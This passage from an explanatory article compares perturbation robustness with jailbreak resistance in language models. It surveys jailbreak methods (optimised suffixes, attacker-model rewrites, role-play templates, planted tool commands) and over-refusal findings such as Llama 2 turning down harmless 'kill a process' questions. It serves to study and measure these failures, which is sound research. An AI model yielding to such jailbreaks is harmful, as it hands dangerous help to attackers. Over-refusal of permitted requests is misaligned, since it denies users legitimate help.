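# Adversarial robustness and safety in language models: why a model can resist small perturbations and still be jailbroken

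## Two properties: stable answers under small changes, and refusal of harmful requests

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research on it has concerned image classifiers, which assign photographs labels such as "cat" or "dog". Developers of large language models usually use "safety" to mean a different ability, that of refusing to help with fraud, weapons and the like, however the user phrases the request. A model can have either ability without the other, but people often confuse them, partly because researchers use one name for both.

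The image case is older and simpler. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the interest in small changes to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who slightly altered the pixels of images that a good classifier had labelled correctly and found that it labelled the new versions differently. The two versions typically look the same to a person. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to cause such an error. Researchers then set limits on how much the attacker may change. A colour image stores each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and a common rule lets the attacker move each number by at most 8 steps, written 8/255, which is about three per cent of the scale. The attack succeeds if any change within that limit flips the label, for example from cat to dog. This rule is still a standard test. *VanillaBench*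 (2026) draws on a public leaderboard with 98 models built to withstand changes of this size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

A base language model has been trained only to continue text from an enormous corpus, and it picks up undesirable knowledge and behaviour in the process (*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, 2025). Developers therefore train it further to be harmless, helpful and honest. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it typically consists of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe prompts, and OpenAI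 had to train later versions to refuse them (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, *XSTest*, 2023).

A jailbreak is any input that gets a safety-tuned model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. *HARC* (2026) lists several types: meaningless strings added to a request, persuasive rewrites, automated trial and error, conversations that approach the subject over several turns, and disguised text. It reports that all of these still get past the training of frontier models, which refuse the same requests when asked directly.

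### The definitions

Let x be an input, f(x) the model's answer to it, and B(x) a set of altered versions of x, stated in advance. The model has perturbation robustness at x when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

For the image classifier, B(x) is the set of all images that differ from x by at most 8/255 in any pixel value. For a language model, B(x) might be the set of all versions of a question with up to two typing errors. The wording of a language model's reply varies from one run to the next, so f(x) has to stand for the part of the reply that matters, such as the answer to a sum or the decision to refuse.

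*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives a graded version of this property, the largest distance between f(x) and f(x′) that any x′ in the set can produce. The formula above holds when that maximum is zero. Computing the maximum exactly is infeasible in most practical cases, so researchers bound it instead. An attack that finds a bad x′ gives a lower bound, and a certificate, which is a mathematical proof about the model, gives an upper bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) measures correctness instead of sameness. It takes the largest error an attacker can cause on each test example within the limit, then averages these errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer for every x′ in the set therefore satisfies the formula but scores badly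 on the measure of Carlini and colleagues.

For safety, let g(x) be the full text of the reply and H the set of harmful texts. The model is safe when

g(x) is not in H, for every input x whatever,

subject to the condition that it stays useful on harmless requests. The side condition is part of the ordinary meaning. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) states the expectation as refusing unsafe requests while complying with safe ones, and without its second half a model could pass by never helping anyone. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is over-refusal.

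Nobody has a formal definition of H in the safety formula. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers test the safety of language models, defines it by the developer's own guidelines, so H differs from company to company. The reply g(x) is also random, because a chatbot samples its words. Beyer and colleagues point out that submitting the same prompt many times is often enough to get a harmful reply from a frontier model. In practice, "never" therefore has to mean "with very small probability".

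Jailbreak resistance is how reliably a model withholds harmful help when someone tries to get it. It is the version of safety that people can measure, usually by the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this measurement in four steps: researchers start with a list of harmful requests, turn each into an attack prompt (by adding a suffix, say, or by leaving it alone), run the model, and have a judge score each response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attack success rate is the share of 1s. The judge may be a person or a simple word-matching rule, but it is now usually another language model, and such judges make mistakes.

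Success rates from different jailbreak studies can be hard to compare. If one jailbreak scores 65% and another 40%, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this alone does not make the first method better, because the figures may estimate different things, with one study taking the best of many tries per request and the other a single try. Small samples add uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that with 75 successes on 150 requests, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 58%. Most jailbreak studies also treat safety as refusal, which Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question. A model that answers a request for a bomb with a page of vague chemistry has not refused, but its output is not in H. A success rate of zero on a list of attacks is only evidence for the claim that a model is safe on every input, whereas one real success refutes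 it.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that the field uses "robustness" inconsistently. They use it to mean a model's ability to stay within its developer's guidelines under attack, but note that it often refers to the stability of the output under constrained changes to the input. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tries 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models, describes models as strongly robust when they refuse a large share of jailbreak prompts. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) uses the word in a third sense, to mean that refusals survive when the input is unchanged but engineers round the model's weights to save memory, or noise enters the weights or internal signals.

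### An attacker with a starting point, and one without

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attack and defence research on language models has made no real progress. They also explain that perturbation robustness comes with a limit on the attacker, while safety does not, because the two properties are about different things.

If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the classifier returns "dog", the classifier is correct. That answer is an error only if the altered picture still shows a cat, so researchers needed a rule for when an altered picture counts as the same. They chose a limit on pixel changes as a crude substitute for such a rule. Without that limit, only a model that gives every input the same answer would satisfy f(x′) = f(x) for all x′.

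An attacker seeking harmful text does not have to keep the prompt close to an original. Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as harmful whether they come in reply to a blunt question, a role-play, a hundred pages of padding or a string of gibberish. Refusal is judged only by the output, so it has to hold for every possible input. Rando and colleagues add that an attacker can also get the dangerous instructions by retraining the language model, whereas retraining an image classifier to make it fail achieves nothing of interest.

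Well before chatbots, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit: a given image with undetectable changes, a given image with any changes that keep its content, anything that looks unsuspicious, anything that carries a required payload, or anything at all. Their example of an attacker who must preserve content is a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate may crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers will tolerate that, as long as the match remains watchable. Jailbreaks belong in the last category, or in the one before it if the particular help the prompt has to obtain counts as a required payload.

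Schwinn and colleagues explain that in image research, an evaluator could check a test by removing the limit on how much an attack may change the image. The attack must then succeed every time, because the attacker can substitute another picture, so if the defence still appeared to hold, the evaluation was faulty. This check doesn't work for language models. When Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025, even unlimited attacks on language models often failed without considerable manual effort, so a failed attack might mean either that the model was strong or that the attacker was weak.

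Rando and colleagues report that some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same asymmetry, because the chatbot's task seems simpler. A classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never label a cat that way, which requires getting the context right each time, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid ever printing instructions for explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues respond that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful question into parts that each look innocent. This is a good response, but the difficulty then becomes drawing the boundary of H, and defining H one text at a time may not even be the right approach when the harm comes from several replies combined.

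The other objection is that a bound on jailbreak attacks is possible. Rando and colleagues accept in principle that one could restrict attackers to a prefix of fixed length or to limited edits of a sentence, but they observe that the field has mostly preferred to study unlimited attackers. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built such a bound in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Their threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do, requires that the prompt could plausibly occur in ordinary text.

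To test for that, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The estimated probability that token b follows token a is

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs),

with a small correction so that pairs absent from the corpus do not get probability zero. They then slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven neighbouring pairs, and its perplexity is

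[1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7),

the geometric mean of the seven inverse probabilities. Common phrases give low values and random characters give enormous ones. Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold at 38,276, a generous figure that lets 99.9% of real text through, and an attack counts only if the prompt stays below it.

The limit made the most successful attack somewhat less effective. This attack, a random search over added tokens, had an average success rate of 89% across ten open models from 2023 and 2024 without the limit, and 82% after Boreiko and colleagues adapted the search to it. On one older model, Llama2-7b, the rate fell from 82% to 63%. A method in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose stayed at 13%, as one would expect, since fluent prose already meets the limit.

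Boreiko and colleagues have shown that one can state a precise limit, compare attacks fairly under it, and enforce it as a filter that wrongly stops about one text in a thousand. Unlike the pixel limit, which draws a ball around a given input, theirs is a condition on the prompt alone. They call the first kind of threat model "instance-based" and the second "property-based". The pixel limit also follows roughly from what it means to label a picture correctly, but their limit doesn't follow from what safety means. The argument of Rando and colleagues still holds on this point, because a harmful reply to a prompt with a perplexity of 40,000 is still harmful.

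### Four toy models

The relation between the two properties is easier to see in invented models than in real ones. Suppose the invented models receive sums and requests for help, and some of the requests are harmful. Let B(x) contain every version of the input x with up to two typing errors.

- Complier answers everything competently, typos or no typos, including harmful requests.
- Refuser returns the same sentence of apology to every input.
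- Stumbler refuses every harmful request however the user puts it, and helps with the rest, but gets sums wrong when they contain typos.
- Literalist gets its sums right despite typos and also refuses harmful requests despite typos, but complies when someone rewords them.

| Model | Sums stable under typos | Refusals stable under typos | No harmful reply to any input | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
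| Complier | yes | has none | no | yes |
| Refuser | yes, by never answering | yes | yes | no |
| Stumbler | no | yes | yes | yes, except on misspelt sums |
| Literalist | yes | yes | no | yes |

Complier never refuses, so its decision never changes. It has perfect perturbation robustness and no safety. Mistral's small open model was close to this in 2023. Röttger and colleagues found that it fully refused only two of 250 harmless prompts and complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

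Refuser satisfies both formulas and fails only the side condition about usefulness. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", and Meta's Llama 2 showed a milder form of this problem in their tests. With its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's words), it fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. For example, it turned down a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*.

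Stumbler and Literalist show without any trick that the two properties are separate. Stumbler is unreliable but safe. Getting a misspelt sum wrong is a defect, but the model doesn't give harmful instructions. Literalist is more worrying because a tester who adds typos to a list of harmful requests and counts refusals will give it full marks. It would also do well on plainly worded requests with no attack, as GPT-4 did in 2023 when it refused all but one of the 200 unsafe prompts from Röttger and colleagues. They warn that these prompts are not a comprehensive test of safety.

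The two properties are less separate in real models. A model that misreads typos in sums may well misread them in harmful requests too. Whether it does depends on how language models work and can't be settled from the definitions alone.

If a model is safe on all inputs, then by definition no perturbation can turn a refusal into harmful help, because the altered request x′ is itself an input. Typo tests are therefore worth running, since a single typo that unlocks harmful help proves the model unsafe. Carlini and colleagues make a parallel point about images. A model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, but resisting those changes does not imply that it will resist such attackers.

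But the entailment covers only harmful requests, not sums, which is why Stumbler is possible. It also does not guarantee that the model will still refuse the misspelt request. A safe model might misread it and give a harmless, unrelated answer, such as a soup recipe.

The inference fails in the other direction. Suppose a model refuses every request x on a list D and keeps refusing under every change in B(x). This establishes safety only if every input that could draw out a harmful reply lies in one of these neighbourhoods, and Literalist shows how that condition can fail. The neighbourhoods cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. Replacing any two tokens of a ten-token request produces about 10¹¹ of them, so a thousand such requests cover at most about 10¹⁴. Nearly all the remaining texts are nonsense, but they include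 the same requests phrased politely, framed as fiction or written in Portuguese.

### Why perfect stability would be a fault

Stability becomes too strict a requirement if we enlarge the neighbourhoods to include the rewordings. Let B(x) be every text that can be made from x by adding, deleting or replacing one word, and require stability at every x. Any text can be turned into any other through a chain of one-word edits, and the answer has to stay the same at each step. The model must therefore give the same answer to everything, as Refuser does.

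"How do I kill a process?" is a question about stopping a running computer program. Changing one word turns it into "How do I kill a person?" A good model must answer the first question and refuse the second, so its decision must not be stable under that edit. Röttger and colleagues built their test from such pairs. They wrote 250 harmless prompts that borrow the vocabulary of harmful ones, then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". They attributed wrongful refusals of the harmless prompts to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacts more to certain words than to the meaning of the sentence.

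Real models make this mistake. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) shows a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, saying it could not assist with illegal or harmful activities, even though "kill" has a harmless meaning here. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* documents the opposite mistake, in which models' refusals change with personality traits that a developer writes into the system prompt, although those traits have no bearing on whether the request is harmful.

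A model makes a sensitivity error when it changes its answer although the input's meaning is the same, and an invariance error when it keeps its answer although the meaning has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that, for images, reducing one kind of error can increase the other. In the paper's standard example of an invariance error, an attacker turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and the classifier still labels it a 3.

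The trade-off arises from how distance is measured. A distance measure is aligned if, for any input, everything with the same meaning is nearer than everything with a different meaning. Pixel distance is far from aligned, since a few well-placed strokes change a digit and a lot of faint noise does not. Suppose the model must keep its answer the same within some radius of an input. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different meaning, some harmless variations lie outside it and can still fool the model. If the radius is larger, it includes inputs with a different meaning, which the model must then get wrong.

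Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, changing each pixel by up to 0.4 of the brightness range could not alter its correct answer. They edited 50 digits by hand within that limit to look like other digits, then asked people to label them. The classifier agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered should have altered the answer. The researchers also used an automatic procedure to alter digits within the same limit. On the altered digits that people did read differently, a network with no defence agreed with them in 51% of cases, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust models. All these results are on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, which they chose because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes.

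Language models show the same pattern in milder form. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to keep its answer when an attacker swaps words for synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But when they replaced one word with its opposite, which should usually change the answer, the model wrongly kept its answer in 63% of cases, up from 56% before this training. A second model showed a larger increase, from 56% to 67%.

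Chen and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they trained the model to treat synonyms as near and antonyms as far, success rates fell to about 26% for synonym attacks and 34% for antonym attacks. Both rates are lower than under ordinary training, though training on synonyms alone reduced the synonym rate much further. Much of the trade-off therefore comes from rewarding stability alone, and adding examples of edits that should change the answer can partly reduce it.

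It is doubtful that they could recover much of it in general, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could label every new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The same applies to refusals. A neighbourhood that contained every rewording of "how do I kill a person?" but excluded the question about killing a process would already be a perfect detector of that harmful request, and a developer who had that detector would no longer need the neighbourhood.

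## Typos and word swaps on ordinary tasks, and their link to jailbreaks

Experiments are needed to show whether real training produces a model like Stumbler, which is safe but unreliable on misspelt sums. Safety fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that the model uses to read ordinary questions, so it could plausibly change how the model handles typos in them. The model might handle typos better, because the people who rate its answers reward it for catching what a user meant, or worse, if nearly all the training examples are neatly typed.

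### Does safety training steady ordinary answers?

An early test suggested that language models are brittle. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) put 1,000 questions to seven open models. They picked questions that invite a long answer, then altered each one by misspelling random words, swapping nearby words, or substituting synonyms. They made each kind of change at three strengths, affecting 10%, 20% or 33% of the sentence, so every question had nine altered versions.

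A long answer is rarely just right or wrong. The researchers therefore used a reward model, which is a language model trained on people's preferences to score how helpful an answer is. They then calculated a drop rate,

(average score on clean questions − average score on altered questions) / average score on clean questions.

One question asked what "veronica" means in English. When the researchers mistyped the name as "vejonica", the model Beaver described a small village in Serbia, and its score fell from 42.3 to 30.6.

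Llama-7B is a base model, Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after instruction tuning (training on example answers to instructions), and Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B after reinforcement learning from human feedback designed to make it safer. The researchers also tested Llama 2 before and after the tuning that turned it into a chat model.

| Model | Stage | Clean score | Score under heavy misspelling | Average drop over all nine versions |
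|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | base | 22.6 | 15.7 | 7.81% |
| Alpaca-7B | instruction-tuned | 37.2 | 27.7 | 7.80% |
| Beaver-7B | safety-tuned | 43.2 | 28.4 | 10.98% |
| Llama 2 7B | base | 50.2 | 44.6 | 4.89% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | chat-tuned | 60.8 | 48.2 | 5.41% |

Wang, Ma and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that robustness tends to fall as fine-tuning proceeds. On these averages, Llama lost nothing after instruction tuning and about three percentage points after the safety stage. Llama 2 lost half a point after chat tuning.

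Beaver looks better in the scores behind the averages. Under heavy misspelling it loses 14.8 points, or 34% of its score, while Llama loses 6.9 points, or 31%. But Beaver's score on heavily misspelt questions is still higher than Llama's on clean ones, so someone who types badly is better off with Beaver than with Llama. The misspellings do remove most of Beaver's lead over Alpaca, which shrinks from 6.0 points to 0.7.

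The percentages also depend on an arbitrary zero point. A reward model learns only which of two answers people prefer, so its scale has no natural zero, and the zero in these figures comes from how the researchers normalised the scores. If the zero were ten points higher, Llama's score would fall from 12.6 to 5.7 and Beaver's from 33.2 to 18.4. Both would lose as many points as before, but the drop rates would be 55% for Llama and 45% for Beaver, so Llama would look like the more brittle model.

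The size of the drop also depends on the kind of change. Heavy misspelling produced text that people can barely read, such as "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla". On swaps and synonyms alone, the average drop is 1.8% for Llama, 4.0% for Alpaca and 5.4% for Beaver, so more of the increase comes with instruction tuning than with the safety stage. Llama 2 loses about 2% on these milder changes both before and after chat tuning.

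Beaver's figures need particular caution. The reward model came from the same project as Beaver, and the researchers chose the 1,000 questions by the length of Beaver's own answers. Both choices probably raise Beaver's scores on clean questions and so exaggerate its drop on altered ones. Beaver's final training stage also wasn't purely about safety, since it raised the helpfulness score by 6.0 points but improved the harmfulness score, which came from a second scoring model, by only 1.9.

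Those harm ratings don't suggest that safety training made the models more brittle. The altered questions worsened the ratings by an average of 7.5% for both Alpaca and Beaver. For Llama 2, the figure was 6.2% before chat tuning and 0.3% after. But the questions were ordinary ones, and Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their changes weren't meant to draw out harmful answers.

Later studies used tasks with right answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, compared nine base models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families with their instruction-tuned versions in up to twelve languages. Their program imitates human typing errors. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed by different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged so that arithmetic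 problems stay the same. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 of the resulting sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 out of 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout.

The instruction-tuned models started with higher scores but often lost at least as many points as their base versions. On mathematical word problems, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% correct to about 33% when the text contained four typos for every ten words. Scores fell much less when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, presumably because a model can often guess the answer from the gist. Zhao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves performance without improving robustness.

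Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, report the opposite, that instruction-tuned models are more resilient. But their test used no typos. They took prompts whose instructions a program can check and changed the instructions themselves, so that a request for exactly two answers became a request for exactly four. A good model should change its answer in response, so the test measures how well a model follows unfamiliar instructions, which is what instruction tuning teaches, rather than its robustness to perturbations.

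They also tested the effect of typos on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They tested four of the models in both base and tuned versions, and the table shows the results when half the words in each question contained a typo.

| Model | Version | Clean | With typos | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | base | 49.6 | 44.6 | 5.0 | 10.1% |
| | tuned | 56.9 | 52.3 | 4.6 | 8.1% |
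| Gemma 7B | base | 61.8 | 58.3 | 3.4 | 5.5% |
| | tuned | 50.2 | 43.6 | 6.6 | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 63.4 | 57.7 | 5.8 | 9.1% |
| | tuned | 68.0 | 60.9 | 7.1 | 10.5% |
| Mistral 7B | base | 59.1 | 52.7 | 6.4 | 10.9% |
| | tuned | 59.6 | 53.9 | 5.7 | 9.6% |

Tuning helped two models and hurt the other two, but that count overstates the differences. When Kodavali and Singh regenerated the typos at random, MMLU scores typically varied by half a point to a point. Only Gemma 7B shows a gap between base and tuned versions well beyond that. Its base version did better, and it is also the only model whose clean score fell after tuning.

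Another of their results looks like a fault in the experiment. They describe Gemma 2 2B as robust on a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 7% on clean questions to 22% with a few typos. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing would earn roughly 10%. The clean score is below that, so it is more likely that the run failed than that typos help the model.

The studies disagree partly because they measure robustness differently. Suppose typos lower a base model's score from 30 to 20 and its tuned version's score from 48 to 33. The tuned version loses more points (15 against 10) but a slightly smaller share of its score (31% against 33%), and it still scores higher, so it could be called either more brittle or more robust. Neither measure of the loss shows whether individual answers changed, since a model can keep the same average while getting different questions wrong.

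Models labelled "instruction-tuned" have usually had safety training as well as training in style and in following instructions, so comparing base and chat versions tests all of this at once. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) separates the stages by using the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models, which have versions available from after each one. The experiment left the text unchanged but split it into single letters instead of the usual words and pieces of words. The base models couldn't produce sensible replies, scoring at best 0.32 for spelling and 0.26 for grammar. The finished models did far better, and much of the improvement came in the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

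This is the clearest case of tuning making models steadier, although no typist could make this change by accident. It still doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the first stage teaches a model to follow instructions in general. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on sets of examples that differ only in whether they include refusals, then compare how the copies handle typos. None of these studies did that. The step from Alpaca to Beaver comes closest, despite its drawbacks, and it suggests at most a modest loss of robustness.

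### Do steadier models resist jailbreaks better?

Even if safety training doesn't affect how well a model handles typos, models that handle typos well might also resist jailbreaks better. Greater capability could help a model both understand a misspelt question and recognize a disguised request for weapon instructions. If so, a typo test would be an easier substitute for a jailbreak test.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) has the best data on this, though its aim was to find out which safety benchmarks, meaning standard tests with a fixed scoring rule, mostly measure a model's general capability. A company could present progress on such a benchmark as progress on safety when it had only built a bigger model.

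They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the models, then found the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most. For model i, that is

capability(i) = w₁B(i,1) + w₂B(i,2) + … + w₁₂B(i,12),

where B(i,j) is the model's rescaled score on test j and the w's are the weights. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which in the absence of ties is

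ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues report these values as percentages.

Two benchmarks test perturbations on ordinary tasks. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and alters them with typos, word swaps, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences that fooled BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. AdvGLUE++ uses stronger word changes, optimised to fool Alpaca and two similar chat models.

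Three other benchmarks apply jailbreaks to a standard list of harmful requests. The first wraps the requests in templates that people had written and shared. The second uses Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes and refines persuasive prompts. The third uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds an optimised suffix, a string of tokens that is found by automated search and often means nothing to a reader.

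| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | answer correctly | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | answer correctly | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refuse | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | refuse | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG suffixes | refuse | −28.4% | −9.2% |

Ren and colleagues set up every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. For jailbreaks, the score is the share of attacks that fail, so a negative correlation with capability means that more capable models tended to resist fewer attacks.

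The more capable of these 26 models seem to have been no more resistant to jailbreaks, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that capability makes models easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the TAP correlation does. All three correlations are closer to zero when training compute replaces the capability score.

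Scores on the plain GLUE questions that AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ start from already had a 61.7% correlation with capability. Adding AdvGLUE's typos and word swaps only changed this to 65.5%, about the average correlation between one capability test and another (67.5%). For these models, AdvGLUE was mostly another test of general ability. Ren and colleagues say the same of AdvGLUE++, but its correlation was 45.8%, well below that of plain GLUE, so its stronger attacks may have measured something separate from general ability.

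The figure is high partly because AdvGLUE measures a model's accuracy on altered questions without comparing it to accuracy on the originals. A model that falls from 90% to 80% therefore scores higher than one that stays at 70%. The correlation shows that capable models answer perturbed questions well, but not that they lose less accuracy than others, which was the question with Llama and Beaver.

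The table compares each benchmark with capability and never compares AdvGLUE with the jailbreak tests directly. It does limit what such a comparison could find. If two tests have correlations a and b with capability across the same models, then their correlation with each other must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For AdvGLUE and the human-written jailbreaks, this gives a range from −92% to +51%. The two tests can't rank the models in nearly the same order, so one is a poor substitute for the other, but they could still agree moderately.

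### Why suffixes belong with jailbreaks

A meaningless suffix looks more like a typo than a persuasive story. It is a small addition to an otherwise unchanged request, and an automated search finds it much as an image attack finds which pixels to change. The GCG result falls between zero and the results for the two kinds of readable jailbreak. If the form of the added text mattered most, the GCG result should resemble the AdvGLUE results instead.

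*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) supports this grouping. It reanalyses the data from Ren and colleagues to compare the benchmarks that didn't track capability with one another. Many pairs were barely correlated, but the three jailbreak tests clearly correlated with each other, and the study merged them into one ranking. Models that resisted fluent prompts also tended to resist gibberish.

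Whether a model is robust therefore seems to depend on the task. In AdvGLUE the model has to work out the right answer despite the noise, and a more capable model is better at that. In the jailbreak tests it has to withhold an answer it may well know, and being able to work out answers doesn't make it inclined to withhold them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points to a related difference. An attacker can make a classifier fail on any input, including harmless ones, whereas a jailbreak is possible only when the prompt asks for objectionable content.

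The image results in *Safetywashing* complicate this account. Ren and colleagues tested 63 image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs continually re-optimised to make the model fail. The classifiers' scores on a fixed collection of naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. For their scores against attacks that changed pixels by up to 8/255, the correlation was −41.8%. Both tests measure whether the model labels images correctly, so the task can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests may track capability more closely than adaptive attacks do.

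That explanation works for images but not for the language results, because the jailbreak prompts were fixed too. They were transfer attacks, built against some models and then tried unchanged on others. The image classifiers had another reason to show a negative correlation, since adversarial training often lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. For language models, the task is still the better explanation, although the evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks.

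### What later tests found

*Safetywashing* used transfer attacks, which limits what it can show about jailbreak resistance. A suffix tuned to one model may fail on a second model, even though a new search against the second might succeed. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small. A model with half a billion parameters may fail to give harmful help because it can't write a coherent answer to anything, but the benchmark still counts it as resistant.

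Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, avoided the first problem by attacking each model directly. Their attackers were language models that wrote jailbreak prompts and revised them over up to 25 attempts. The study covered 29 targets, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than 600 pairings of attacker and target.

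More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. The success rate fell gradually as a target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's, then dropped rapidly once the target scored higher. Four early Llama models resisted far more attacks than their modest capability predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting a curve to the results. They attribute such exceptions to heavy safety tuning.

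They describe their finding as consistent with *Safetywashing*, since both report a negative correlation. But the two results point in opposite directions, because they measured capability against successful attacks and *Safetywashing* measured it against failed ones. The early Llama models may explain part of the difference. These models combined low capability with strong resistance, which lowers the correlation between the two, and *Safetywashing* kept models of that kind in its sample.

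A third study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), measured how safely models responded to 50 forbidden requests under three published jailbreak templates. It averaged results across the templates because 11 of 22 models refused every request under one well-known role-play template, so that template no longer separated them. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and safety was close to zero, at +0.08. With newer models added, for a total of 41, it was +0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The rise could be chance, since the interval for the change includes zero.

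Whether this relation is positive or negative evidently depends on which models and attacks a study includes. The developer seems to matter more than capability. Wang, Han and colleagues found that safety scores among the more capable models ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 out of 1. After they adjusted for capability, much of the remaining variation was between companies. That would make sense if resistance depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into safety training, though the data can't prove it.

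Neither of these later studies included a typo test, so the contrast between perturbed questions and jailbreaks still rests on the 2024 data. Wang, Han and colleagues offer some further support for sorting tests by task. They gave harmful multi-step jobs to models running as agents, which can use software tools. After adjustment for capability, models that completed less of this work also tended to be better at resisting the jailbreak templates, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. Another test measured whether the agents ignored stray commands planted in the text their tools returned. Its correlation with jailbreak resistance was only +0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size.

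## Optimised perturbations against safety-tuned models, 2023 to 2025

The jailbreak benchmarks in *Safetywashing* used the same fixed prompts on every model. Running a new search against each model is a stricter test because it can target whatever that model handles worst. However, Schwinn and colleagues warned that a failed search may only mean that the attacker was weak.

### An apparent success for fine-tuning

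In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make three open models produce abusive language. They took harmless conversations between a user and an assistant and let a search program choose up to 30 tokens in the user's part. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained a particular toxic word or phrase of one to three tokens. They chose abuse rather than, for example, weapon instructions because a computer can detect it by searching for the word or phrase.

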